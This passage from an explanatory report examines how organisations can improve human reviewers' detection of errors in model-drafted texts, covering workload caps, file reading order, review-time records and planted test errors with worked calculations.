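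Capping the number of drafts each person reviews allows more time for each draft. In the earlier example, a reviewer with 120 drafts a day let 5.4 errors escape. With a cap of 80 per person, the organisation would need one and a half reviewers for the same 120 drafts. Each draft would get six minutes instead of four, and the search formula predicts that 3.6 errors would escape. Increasing staff by half would remove a third of the escaped errors. This is a calculation, not the result of a trial, and it assumes that reviewers spend the extra minutes checking. If they stop as soon as a draft looks fine, a cap will not reduce the number of errors they miss.

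Shorter sittings should help with fatigue, but a reviewer who stops halfway through a report may have forgotten its first half when she returns.

Changing the reading order takes almost no extra effort. In the code review experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 61% of reviewers found one of the defects when it was in the first file and 36% when it was in the last. If two such reviewers worked independently and read the files in the same order, at least one would find the defect 85% of the time in the first file and 59% of the time in the last. Reading in opposite orders would raise the average only slightly, but the figure would be 75% for either file. It is uncertain whether this would work for prose, because a report read backwards may be hard to follow. Starting with the riskiest section is a simpler option for a single reviewer.

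Records of review time can show that someone approved a text without reading all of it. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word reply takes 75 seconds to read, so someone who approves it after 20 seconds can't have read all of it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did read the text, since they may have been on the phone. If staff know there is a minimum review time, some may also leave documents open until it has passed.

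An organisation could measure its reviewers' detection rate directly by planting test errors, but reliable figures would take time, especially for individual reviewers. Suppose a reviewer handles 40 drafts a day and the organisation plants an error in one of every 20. After ten working days, she will have reviewed 20 drafts with planted errors. If she found 12 of the errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Ten reviewers would together have reviewed 200 such drafts in that time, and if they also found 60% of the errors, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

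Test errors might also reduce the low-prevalence effect, as short bursts of practice did in the image-search experiments. If 1% of drafts are faulty and the organisation plants errors in another 5%, reviewers see faulty drafts about six times as often. Reviewers would need feedback on the errors they missed, as in those experiments. The test errors would also have to resemble the model's own, because reviewers who are tested mostly on spelling mistakes may learn to look for spelling mistakes. The software would have to hold back every draft with a planted error, or a reviewer who missed one could send a wrong dose to a patient.
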